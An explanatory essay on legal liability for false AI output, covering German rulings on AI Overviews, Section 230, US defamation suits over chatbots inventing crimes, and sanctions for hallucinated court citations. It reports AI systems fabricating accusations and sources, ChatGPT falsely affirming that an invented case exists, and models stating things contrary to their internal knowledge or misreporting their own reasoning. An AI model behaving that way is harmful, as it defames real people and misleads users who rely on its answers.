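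The Berlin court found that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI answer as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own, even if the answer does not mention its sources. It also found that Google had no decisive influence over the content of the answers, which depended on what other people had published.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the two decisions need not conflict. The Berlin answers largely reflected the search results, whereas the Munich overviews added allegations, judgments and advice that the sources did not contain. Trademark law also applies a different test from the law of reputation: Google can be responsible for a sentence about perfume without being in the perfume business. These differences reconcile the outcomes, but the courts still disagree about which kind of control matters. The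 Munich court thought that Google alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court thought that Google did not steer the content. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because Google designs the system that writes the sentences but does not choose each sentence.

### Section 230 in the United States

American law starts from a position far more favourable to internet companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) provides that nobody who runs an interactive computer service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this protection even when the company knew about the lie and left it up, whereas a European host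 that did so would lose its immunity.

The protection covers only information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A single statement can have more than one provider, so a company that helped create it isn't protected just because someone else helped too.

Long before chatbots, courts had to decide how much a website could help create content before losing immunity for it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a roommate-matching website that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to sort the listings. The court held that the site had helped to develop this potentially discriminatory content and so was not immune for it, but that it remained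 immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. Since then, courts have usually asked whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

The older case most like an AI Overview is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley found a Google search result that placed his name just after the words "indecency with a child". The phrase came from a different case in the same list of court decisions, and Google's software had cut the text between them. Every word came from the source, but the result left a seriously false impression. Another federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because automatically shortening someone else's text did not make Google its author.

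Supporters of immunity for chatbots use decisions like this to argue that a language model also rearranges what others have written, only more thoroughly, and does so in response to a user's prompt. A model that searches the web before answering is even more like a search engine. Supporters also argue that a company that had to defend a lawsuit over any of billions of answers might withdraw a useful service or stop it from discussing real people. Congress passed Section 230 partly to prevent that sort of caution.

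The opposing argument is simpler, and it is hard to answer when a model invents facts. If a model makes up a criminal conviction, no other person provided that information. The user asked a question, and the training data did not contain the false statement. The company's system composed it, which looks like creation "in part" at the very least. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly remarked that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. The Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark has no legal force. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

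A court could protect a passage that a chatbot quotes from a newspaper but not a detail that the chatbot added. That would fit the wording of the statute and the *Roommates.com* test fairly well. An American company could then protect itself by keeping its system faithful to its sources, even when the sources were wrong. The Munich judgment gives companies a different incentive, because it held Google responsible for damaging claims that Google might have taken from real reviews.

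Two prominent American rulings of May 2025 left the question undecided because the companies did not rely on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim on other grounds. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, the chatbot's developer argued instead that the constitutional right to free speech protected its output. The federal judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The more a company presents a chatbot's answers as its own expression, the harder it becomes to claim Section 230 protection on the ground that somebody else provided the information.

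## Defamation suits over crimes a model invented

In the leading American defamation cases over chatbots, the companies have relied on ordinary defamation law instead of Section 230. Under that law, a claimant must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact, was at fault, and caused injury. Private individuals generally have to prove negligence, while public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

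Falsity is rarely hard to prove, because the models made up crimes and lawsuits outright. The other elements of defamation are harder to apply. Courts developed them for human authors, who know what they have written and usually address many readers. A chatbot's statement may have only one reader, and perhaps nobody at the company knows it exists.

| Case | False claim at issue | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
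| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | A radio host embezzled money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* (Delaware) | An activist joined the January 6 riot at the US Capitol | Settlement, August 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (Minnesota) | The state's attorney general was suing a solar company | Back in state court, January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | The same activist faced accusations of rape and had a criminal record | Google's motion to dismiss failed, July 2026 |
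| *Keene v. Google* (federal court in Illinois) | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Google's motion to dismiss mostly failed, September 2026 |

None of these claimants has won damages in court. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, checked several such disputes in mid-November 2026 and found no appeal in *Walters* and no ruling on the merits in *Wolf River*.

### The conversation behind *Walters v. OpenAI*

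Mark Walters hosts a syndicated radio show and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl was a longtime friend of Walters and sat on the foundation's board, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

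ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link Riehl gave it, and that it had no information about the period when the foundation filed the complaint. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually described a lawsuit that accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the real complaint contained no such accusation. The ABA Journal reported that Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it.

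Walters sued OpenAI over this one conversation. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* noted, gave no detailed explanation. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the claimant. The judge found that ChatGPT's answer did not communicate a statement of fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could recover no damages, any one of which would have been enough to decide the case for OpenAI.

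### Statements of fact and disclaimers

The first finding depended on how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the reasoning. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". He had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers and knew his version's cutoff date was before the lawsuit. Cason held that such a user would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it. Walters had argued that people expect facts from a research tool, and that a jury should at least decide the question.

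Cason also relied on Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. A case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), treats this admission as one of the two main reasons for the result. It would matter less in Delaware, where the claimant has to show that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, but not that the recipient believed it, as Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

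People who type a name into a search engine know much less than Riehl did. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and agreed to inform on a fellow prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall, in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Keene, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" in 2025 saw Google's AI Overviews describe him as serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. The system may have confused him with Hall. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claims.

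Google argued that all overviews carry a warning about possible mistakes, and that users could easily check the link. Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, summarised Google's brief as saying that the disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that an overview conveyed facts. Judge Thomas Durkin accepted neither argument in his ruling of 14 September 2026. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of his decision. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and seen no disclaimer, and Durkin could not resolve that factual dispute without evidence. He also thought that a citation makes an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts, which gives readers less reason to look further.

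Durkin also distinguished *Walters*. Riehl had chosen to ask a chatbot for a piece of work and had received many signs that the result was false. A person who searches for someone's net worth wants a fact, and Google promises "relevant and reliable information" in describing its search engine. The Munich court had reasoned similarly about AI Overviews.

The protection a company gets from disclaimers may depend on which of the warnings Riehl received mattered most. OpenAI's general notices told every user that answers might be wrong, while ChatGPT's remarks about the link and the dates applied specifically to his request. Goldman, a law professor and a sceptic about such lawsuits, says that if disclaimers are enough, "this litigation genre is moot". AEI, a Washington think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' problems.

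A standard notice has little benefit because a warning beside every answer does not help readers tell false answers from true ones. A warning that appears mainly when the system is likely to be wrong does help, and a calibrated system would give such warnings. Developers therefore have a legal reason to improve calibration if courts give weight only to specific warnings. If courts also accept a standard notice, developers can get the same protection without that work.

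The standard disclaimer may lose force over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that people will increasingly treat AI answers as authoritative despite any disclaimer, which would make it harder to argue that a reasonable user does not take them as fact. This is awkward for developers because making a chatbot more accurate also makes its remaining falsehoods more believable.

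### Publication and the 2.8 million users

Publication requires only one recipient, so a private chat can in principle support a defamation claim. OpenAI argued in *Walters* that it had published nothing, because its terms describe ChatGPT as a tool that assists the user. Benesch, a law firm, asks whether the publisher of a chatbot's answer is the platform, the user or no one. Cason's order did not depend on this question. In *Starbuck*, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

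The more immediate problem is proof. Unlike a newspaper story, a chatbot's false statement appears in someone else's conversation, which the victim usually can't see. Victims can't solve this by asking the chatbot themselves, because a statement that reaches only its subject is not published for the purposes of defamation law.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 outputs from its AI products between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Among other things, the outputs stated that multiple women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, that he had falsely claimed military service, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented all of these claims and their sources. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

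To show that other people had received such statements, Starbuck cited his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who had approached him about them. By far his largest claim of publication rests on the AI's own output, which he says included an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

Google objected that Starbuck was accusing its AI of constant falsehood while asking the court to believe the AI's count of its users. Judge Adams replied that Google was in effect asking the court to infer that the AI never told the truth. Adams wrote that it was at least possible that the system tracks its users and had counted them correctly.

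The exact figure is probably another hallucination, like the accusations Starbuck is suing over. A language model composes a reply from what it learned in training and whatever text or data it is given. Unless Google had connected the model to records of other users' conversations, it had no data to base a count on.

Adams accepted the figure because the case was at the motion to dismiss stage, when the judge must decide whether the claim could succeed if the facts in the complaint were true, and must draw reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour. Delaware's threshold is particularly low, requiring success to be "possible, not probable". Adams expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were viable, and warned that publication might be hard to prove. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two unnamed people would eventually have to give evidence. Claims Journal's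 *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the judge as having put off the novel issues.

*Walters* shows how little a claimant gains from surviving a motion to dismiss. OpenAI's motion failed there too, and sixteen months later the same judge ruled for the company on three independent grounds. Durkin's decision in *Keene* counts for slightly more than Adams's because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. But Durkin also assumed that the claimant's account was true.

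### Whose state of mind counts

Negligence is the easier kind of fault to prove, because it depends on how careful the company was and not on what anyone knew. Walters still failed to prove it, because he produced no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. He argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, making developers liable for every error by their language models, however carefully they operated them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts against such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert in reply.

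A better-prepared claimant might make a stronger case on this element. For example, an expert could testify that a system can check an accusation against the page it cites before attributing a crime to a named person. Such a check might well have caught the overviews about Keene. Goldman points out that a standard based on industry practice favours the largest companies, since OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard". Such a standard also gives a company little legal reason to become more accurate than its competitors, as did the Hangzhou court's approach.

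Actual malice depends on what the defendant knew, and a company knows things only through people. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court case that introduced the standard, concerned an advertisement containing errors that news stories in the newspaper's own files would have revealed. The Court held that the presence of those stories did not prove that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false. The claimant had to show what the people responsible for publishing it knew. Adams applied the same rule, requiring a claimant to "bring home" the state of mind to responsible individuals within the organisation.

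Under this rule, what the model itself represents as true probably does not count. Tests by Ren and colleagues suggest that a model might represent a person as having no criminal record and still state that he has one. AI researchers would call that statement dishonest, but a court would treat the model's internal knowledge much like the newspaper's files, as correct information that the company possessed but nobody responsible had consulted. Actual malice requires something like dishonesty on the part of the company's staff.

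The engineers who build a chatbot know that it makes mistakes, but not which of its statements are mistaken. Recklessness requires a suspicion that the particular statement at issue is probably false. If one in a hundred of a system's statements about living people is false, someone who knows this still has good reason to expect that any particular one is true. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the answer Riehl received was probably false. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that no jury could have found actual malice, given OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination together with its warnings.

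Starbuck's theory avoids this problem by alleging that Google meant to harm him. He says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" designed to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, including him. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on whether a disclaimer can excuse an intentional falsehood.

Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The judge thought it possible that the AI could review its own programming and report accurately on it. There is good reason to doubt this, because some of the models that Betley and colleagues asked about giraffes gave misleading accounts of an estimate they had just made, and a model is in a worse position to report its developers' motives. Emails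 and design documents from Google would be much better evidence, if discovery produces any.

Courts may also infer actual malice from circumstances, such as a motive to defame, a wildly improbable story or a fabricated source. Adams counted in Starbuck's favour the allegation that Google's AI fabricates sources. Inferring malice from a fabricated source makes sense for human authors, because a journalist who invents a source knows it does not exist. But a language model can invent one without any person knowing, so the fabrication is evidence that the system is poor but hardly shows that anyone acted with actual malice.

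### How notice may supply fault

A complaint from the victim can make the company aware that an accusation is false. This matters more for a chatbot than for a printed newspaper, which typically learns of an error after distributing the copies, because a chatbot produces a new answer each time someone asks. If the responsible employees learn on Monday that an accusation is false and the chatbot repeats it on Tuesday, the victim can argue that the company published Tuesday's answer knowing it was false.

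Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, developed this argument in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) and calls the result "notice-and-blocking" liability. He argues that a company may be acting with actual malice if it learns its model is making a specific false allegation and does not take reasonable steps to block it. He would also let private individuals who can prove a loss sue for negligent design, for instance when a company has not checked whether the quotations its model attributes to real newspapers exist.

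Goldman, by contrast, reads the Georgia order to imply that taking steps against hallucination "categorically negates actual malice". If so, a company with good general procedures could ignore an individual complaint with little legal risk. But *Walters* only weakly supports such a broad rule. Walters never asked OpenAI for a retraction, so Cason did not have to consider a company that had ignored a warning. Adams distinguished the case partly for that reason.

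Another objection to liability based on notice is that it gives a company a reason to suppress whatever anyone complains about, whether or not it is true, because each complaint creates a legal risk. This concern influenced the court in *Zeran* when it applied Section 230 to users' posts. A politician who did take a bribe can still send a letter denying it, so American courts have been reluctant to treat a subject's denial, on its own, as proof that a publisher knew a story was false. The objection is weaker when the company can easily check the complaint, as it can when an overview cites a page that does not contain the accusation.

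Starbuck first warned Google in December 2023, when he posted on X about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard had linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, supplied arguments for his execution. A Google employee emailed with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Starbuck sent Google's legal department written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 outputs.

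Neither side gave the court these two notices, so Judge Adams did not know which statements they identified. Adams held that the notices could have identified the same 22 claims and could have reached employees who were able to correct the problem but chose not to. Google argued that notifying its lawyers is not the same as notifying the people who run the model. Adams declined to assume this, since managing an AI product is "certainly a team effort".

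Judging by the list of outputs, the notices probably did not cover everything. The accusations kept changing, from sexual assault to stalking to work in the adult film industry, and the claim about the shooting did not appear until 17 October. A letter sent in August could hardly have warned Google of that claim unless the model had already made it. Starbuck also argues that Google knew in general that its products invented misconduct about him. That knowledge is more specific than knowing that models hallucinate, but less specific than knowing that a particular sentence is false. Adams did not have to decide whether it would be enough at trial, where Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

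Keene seems to have a stronger argument that Google was on notice. He says he complained three times in 2025, and that each time Google apologised and described the statements as errors by its AI. If so, Google knew that they were false. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint of October 2026 includes an overview from June 2026 that repeated a claim he had challenged a year earlier, that he was serving a life sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. He too must prove actual malice, according to Bot Mutiny, and Google had not yet responded to the new complaint.

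The repetition might mean that Google did not care. It could instead mean that Google tried to correct its system and failed, because a language model can word the same falsehood in many ways. In that case, a court would have to consider whether Google should have used a cruder method, such as showing no overview for searches on Keene's name.

In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to correct ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal he had in fact exposed. He did not sue. If notice becomes the usual way to prove fault, companies will have good reason to answer letters like Hood's quickly, but less reason to reduce how often their models invent crimes about people who have not complained.

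### Injury

Defamation law traditionally presumes that certain accusations cause injury, including accusations of serious crime and unfitness for one's profession. Lawyers call this defamation *per se*. Invented crimes often fall into these categories, so the presumption could help people who cannot find out who read a chatbot's answer.

The presumption of damages did not help Walters, who rebutted it by admitting under questioning that the statement had caused him no harm. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had not requested a retraction, as required. The Constitution was another obstacle, since even a private individual must prove actual malice to obtain presumed or punitive damages for a statement on a matter of public concern.

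Presumed damages are easier to win when the false statement does not involve a matter of public concern. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting company wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm had filed for bankruptcy, after an employee confused the firm with one of the firm's former workers. The Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice. If a chatbot wrongly told a landlord that an applicant had gone bankrupt, the mistake would be similar and the audience similarly small. If a court accepted the comparison, an ordinary person might have a stronger claim for presumed damages than a celebrity would.

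Delaware presumes injury in these categories, but Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not described any real damage. Adams found no need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on himself or his family, which had grown after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. English law is stricter. It requires "serious harm", which Tedone notes a claimant would struggle to show if only one reader had seen the statement and that reader did not believe it.

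A business may be able to put a figure on its loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI overview wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. In a letter accompanying its complaint, Wolf River put the damage from Google's defamation in 2024 at $24.7 million, a figure no court has tested. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back on 9 January 2026 because Google had acted too late. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company should have to prove only negligence. If it could also show that customers left because of the overview, it would not need to rely on presumed damages. Together, these points make the case a more serious test of liability than *Walters* was.

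So far only Starbuck is known to have obtained anything from a company, and he did so by settling. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had stated that he took part in the January 6 riot. The two sides announced a settlement that August, in which Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI. They did not disclose any payment. His advice could improve only Meta's models. According to Starbuck's later suit, Google's AI made the same accusation on 15 August, about a week after the announcement, and repeated it three times before the end of the month.

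## Court sanctions for invented citations

Defamation claimants have tried to make AI companies pay for false answers, with little success so far. Judges have found it much easier to penalise people who use chatbots, especially lawyers who cite court decisions that do not exist. Lawyers support their arguments with earlier decisions because judges often have to follow them. A citation gives the names of the parties and where the decision appears in the law reports. A language model can easily imitate this format, so an invented citation looks real until someone checks it.

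### The duty to check

The main rule in American federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a document vouches, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the decisions they cite. Courts also have an inherent power to punish misconduct in their own proceedings. State rules of professional conduct forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of law to a court, and a lawyer who breaks these rules can lose the right to practise.

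The lawyer breaks Rule 11 by filing the document without a reasonable check, even if the other side spots the fake at once.

*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) explains that lawyers may make losing arguments, even long shots, without being sanctioned, as long as the arguments have some chance of success. The degree of fault required for sanctions depends on who initiates them. An opponent must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document, and then has to show only that the filing was objectively unreasonable. When a judge acts unprompted, the federal courts in New York require bad faith, which can include deliberately avoiding the truth.

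### *Mata v. Avianca*

Castel judged the case that made the problem famous. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts, but he had to research federal bankruptcy law and an international aviation treaty to reply. He used ChatGPT, which supplied several decisions that supported Mata's side, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

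Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Castel could not find them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying he was on vacation, then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish", and the case it described changed from a suit over one man's death to a suit by another man whom an airline had refused to let board.

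Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and could not find it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was available in the main legal databases. He did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May, almost three months after the filing.

In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. Castel wrote that fake opinions waste the time of courts and opponents, may deprive clients of genuine arguments, and can damage the reputations of the judges they name.

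ChatGPT's invented cases alone would probably not have led to a sanction. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he had to find bad faith to sanction the lawyers, and he based that finding on their evasions and false statements. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

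### How the penalties have grown

The largest American penalty so far came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. *Oregon AI Sanction*, an account by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, takes its figures from the court's two orders. In early 2025 the claimants' lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real sources. The defendants pointed out the first two fakes in April and suggested that an AI system might have hallucinated them, but Brigandi's next brief, in May, contained six more.

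He then filed amended versions that left out the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. In one place he removed only the quotation marks from an invented quotation. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

| Part of the penalty | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for nonexistent cases | 15 × $500 | $7,500.00 |
| Fine for invented quotations | 8 × $1,000 | $8,000.00 |
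| Defendants' legal fees | Amount the court approved | $94,704.38 |
| Total | | $110,204.38 |

Brigandi owes $95,998.72 of this, and Timothy Murphy owes the rest. Murphy, an Oregon lawyer, sponsored Brigandi's appearance in the court and took almost no part in the case after that.

The Oregon Court of Appeals introduced these per-item fines in December 2025, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*. It fined a lawyer $2,000 for a brief that Lagesen (2025) called "littered with fabricated cases". In March 2026 the same court considered a much worse brief, for which the formula gave a fine of at least $16,500. The court reduced this to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and changed office procedures.

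Clarke doubted that set fines alone would deter lawyers, because they could decide the saving was worth the fine. Suppose a chatbot saves a lawyer ten hours of research at $300 an hour. Even if the court caught all five invented cases in a filing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the lawyer would still be $500 better off. Clarke made that risk much less attractive by adding the opponents' fees.

Clarke also dismissed the claimants' case permanently. Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine clients for their lawyer's bad legal arguments, but Clarke found that Joanne Couvrette, the lead claimant, shared responsibility. Unrebutted evidence suggested that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Brigandi, who maintains that he never used AI, had not paid the $15,500 fine by June 2026. In July, the claimants appealed later rulings in the case.

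Vaquill also summarises several sanctions orders that federal appeals courts have issued in 2026. In February the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and imposed a six-month suspension from practice before the court, mainly because the lawyers had repeatedly failed to be candid. It advised others that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". It also held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a document that cites an invented case, so it generally does not matter whether a person or a program invented it.

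Clarke called *Couvrette* a "notorious outlier", and ordinary fines have hardly grown. In December 2025 the judge in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) put them at $1,000 to $6,000. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American cases involving lawyers for which it had a dollar figure, less than Schwartz and his colleagues had to pay in 2023. The growth has been in suspensions, dismissals and rare large fee awards, which depend heavily on how the lawyer behaves after someone questions a citation.

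English courts take a similar approach but can impose harsher penalties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a claim over emergency housing, and an earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research in a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

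The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It thought that the barrister's conduct could amount to contempt of court, which can carry a prison sentence, but it chose not to start proceedings. For contempt, a lawyer must at least have lacked an honest belief that the material was true, so carelessness alone is not enough. The court also warned that lawyers who deliberately put false material before a court may commit the crime of perverting the course of justice. It held that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers checked their work, because guidance on AI was not enough by itself.

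### Whether sanctions deter

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used record of these cases. NPR (2025) reported that his database had 206 entries in July 2025. It had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

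*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where a court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it. The database omits fakes that nobody noticed and those that a court dealt with without mentioning AI. It also includes cases that ended with a warning, so its total of 2,184 is not a count of sanctions. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as including a professional sanction.

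If sanctions worked, one might expect the numbers to fall. But the number of recorded cases depends on several things besides how careful lawyers are. It can be written roughly as

*N* = *F* × *e* × *d* × *r*,

where *F* is the number of filings written with AI, *e* is the share of them that contain an invented authority, *d* is the share of those that someone detects, and *r* is the share of detected cases that end up in the database. Deterrence should reduce *e*, by making lawyers check more carefully. It might also reduce *F*, if some lawyers stop using AI altogether.

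In 2026, American entries involving lawyers have accumulated at about 2.25 times the 2025 rate. If the number of AI-assisted filings and the chance of detection had each risen by half, that increase would have occurred with no change in lawyers' carelessness. If AI-assisted filings had doubled and the chance of detection had risen by half, the same increase would mean that the error rate had fallen by a quarter. Nobody knows the true figures, but there is evidence that AI use is growing among people who represent themselves. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies in which more than 18% of these people's filings contained writing that detection software attributed to AI, a share that has risen every year since the release of ChatGPT.

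Three years of fines and embarrassing headlines have not stopped invented citations, but sanctions may still have deterred some people despite the rising count. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year, which would measure the error rate without depending on who complained.

Sanctions have at least made it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance. Schwartz could tell Castel that he had not imagined ChatGPT could make up a case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who refused to accept ignorance of the risks, fined the lawyer $1,000 and required three hours of training. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations in their filings because they are right on the merits.

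### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers or their staff, up to early October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and other legal offices. Half of these were solo practices, 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than a thousand. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

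These figures do not prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because they do not account for how much of the country's litigation small firms handle or how many of their lawyers use AI. Still, there is good reason to expect more errors from small-firm lawyers, who are less likely to have a colleague who can check a brief and often have limited access to expensive legal databases. Schwartz blamed his firm's limited subscription for his decision to try ChatGPT.

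Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days. Some of those filings may date from before the first reprimand, so the repetition doesn't necessarily show that deterrence failed.

People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, even more than lawyers. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they have no licence to lose, and a judge may see little point in fining someone who could not afford a lawyer. Many have no practical way to check a legal argument beyond asking another chatbot. For them, a more accurate model would probably do more good than a larger fine.

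The users who pay these penalties also have little influence over the companies that build the models. A firm with a thousand lawyers can demand evidence of accuracy before it signs a contract, but a solo lawyer who cancels a ChatGPT subscription would barely affect OpenAI.

### Legal research tools and citation checkers

The cost can reach a developer only if someone knows whose product made the error, and usually nobody does. Vaquill found that the database listed the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, about four fifths. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 name Claude, and between 30 and 40 name a product made for lawyers. One cannot tell from these numbers which product is the least reliable without knowing how many lawyers use each.

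Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers have the strongest reason to care about sanctions, because courts sanction their customers. Many of these tools search a collection of real legal documents before answering, and some vendors advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that claim in 2024. The leading tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to the summary in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The study defined hallucination broadly, counting wrong answers and answers that cited a real source for something it did not support, so the rate of wholly invented cases was lower.

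Those figures describe products more than two years old, but newer tools still cause problems. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind the legal database Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers", and held that the lawyer should not have left staff to supervise the AI's work.

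Sanctions have also created a market for programs that check citations. Charlotin has developed one called PelAIkan. Such a checker can protect a lawyer without making the underlying model more truthful. A program that checks whether a case exists is also much easier to build than one that judges whether the case supports the lawyer's argument.

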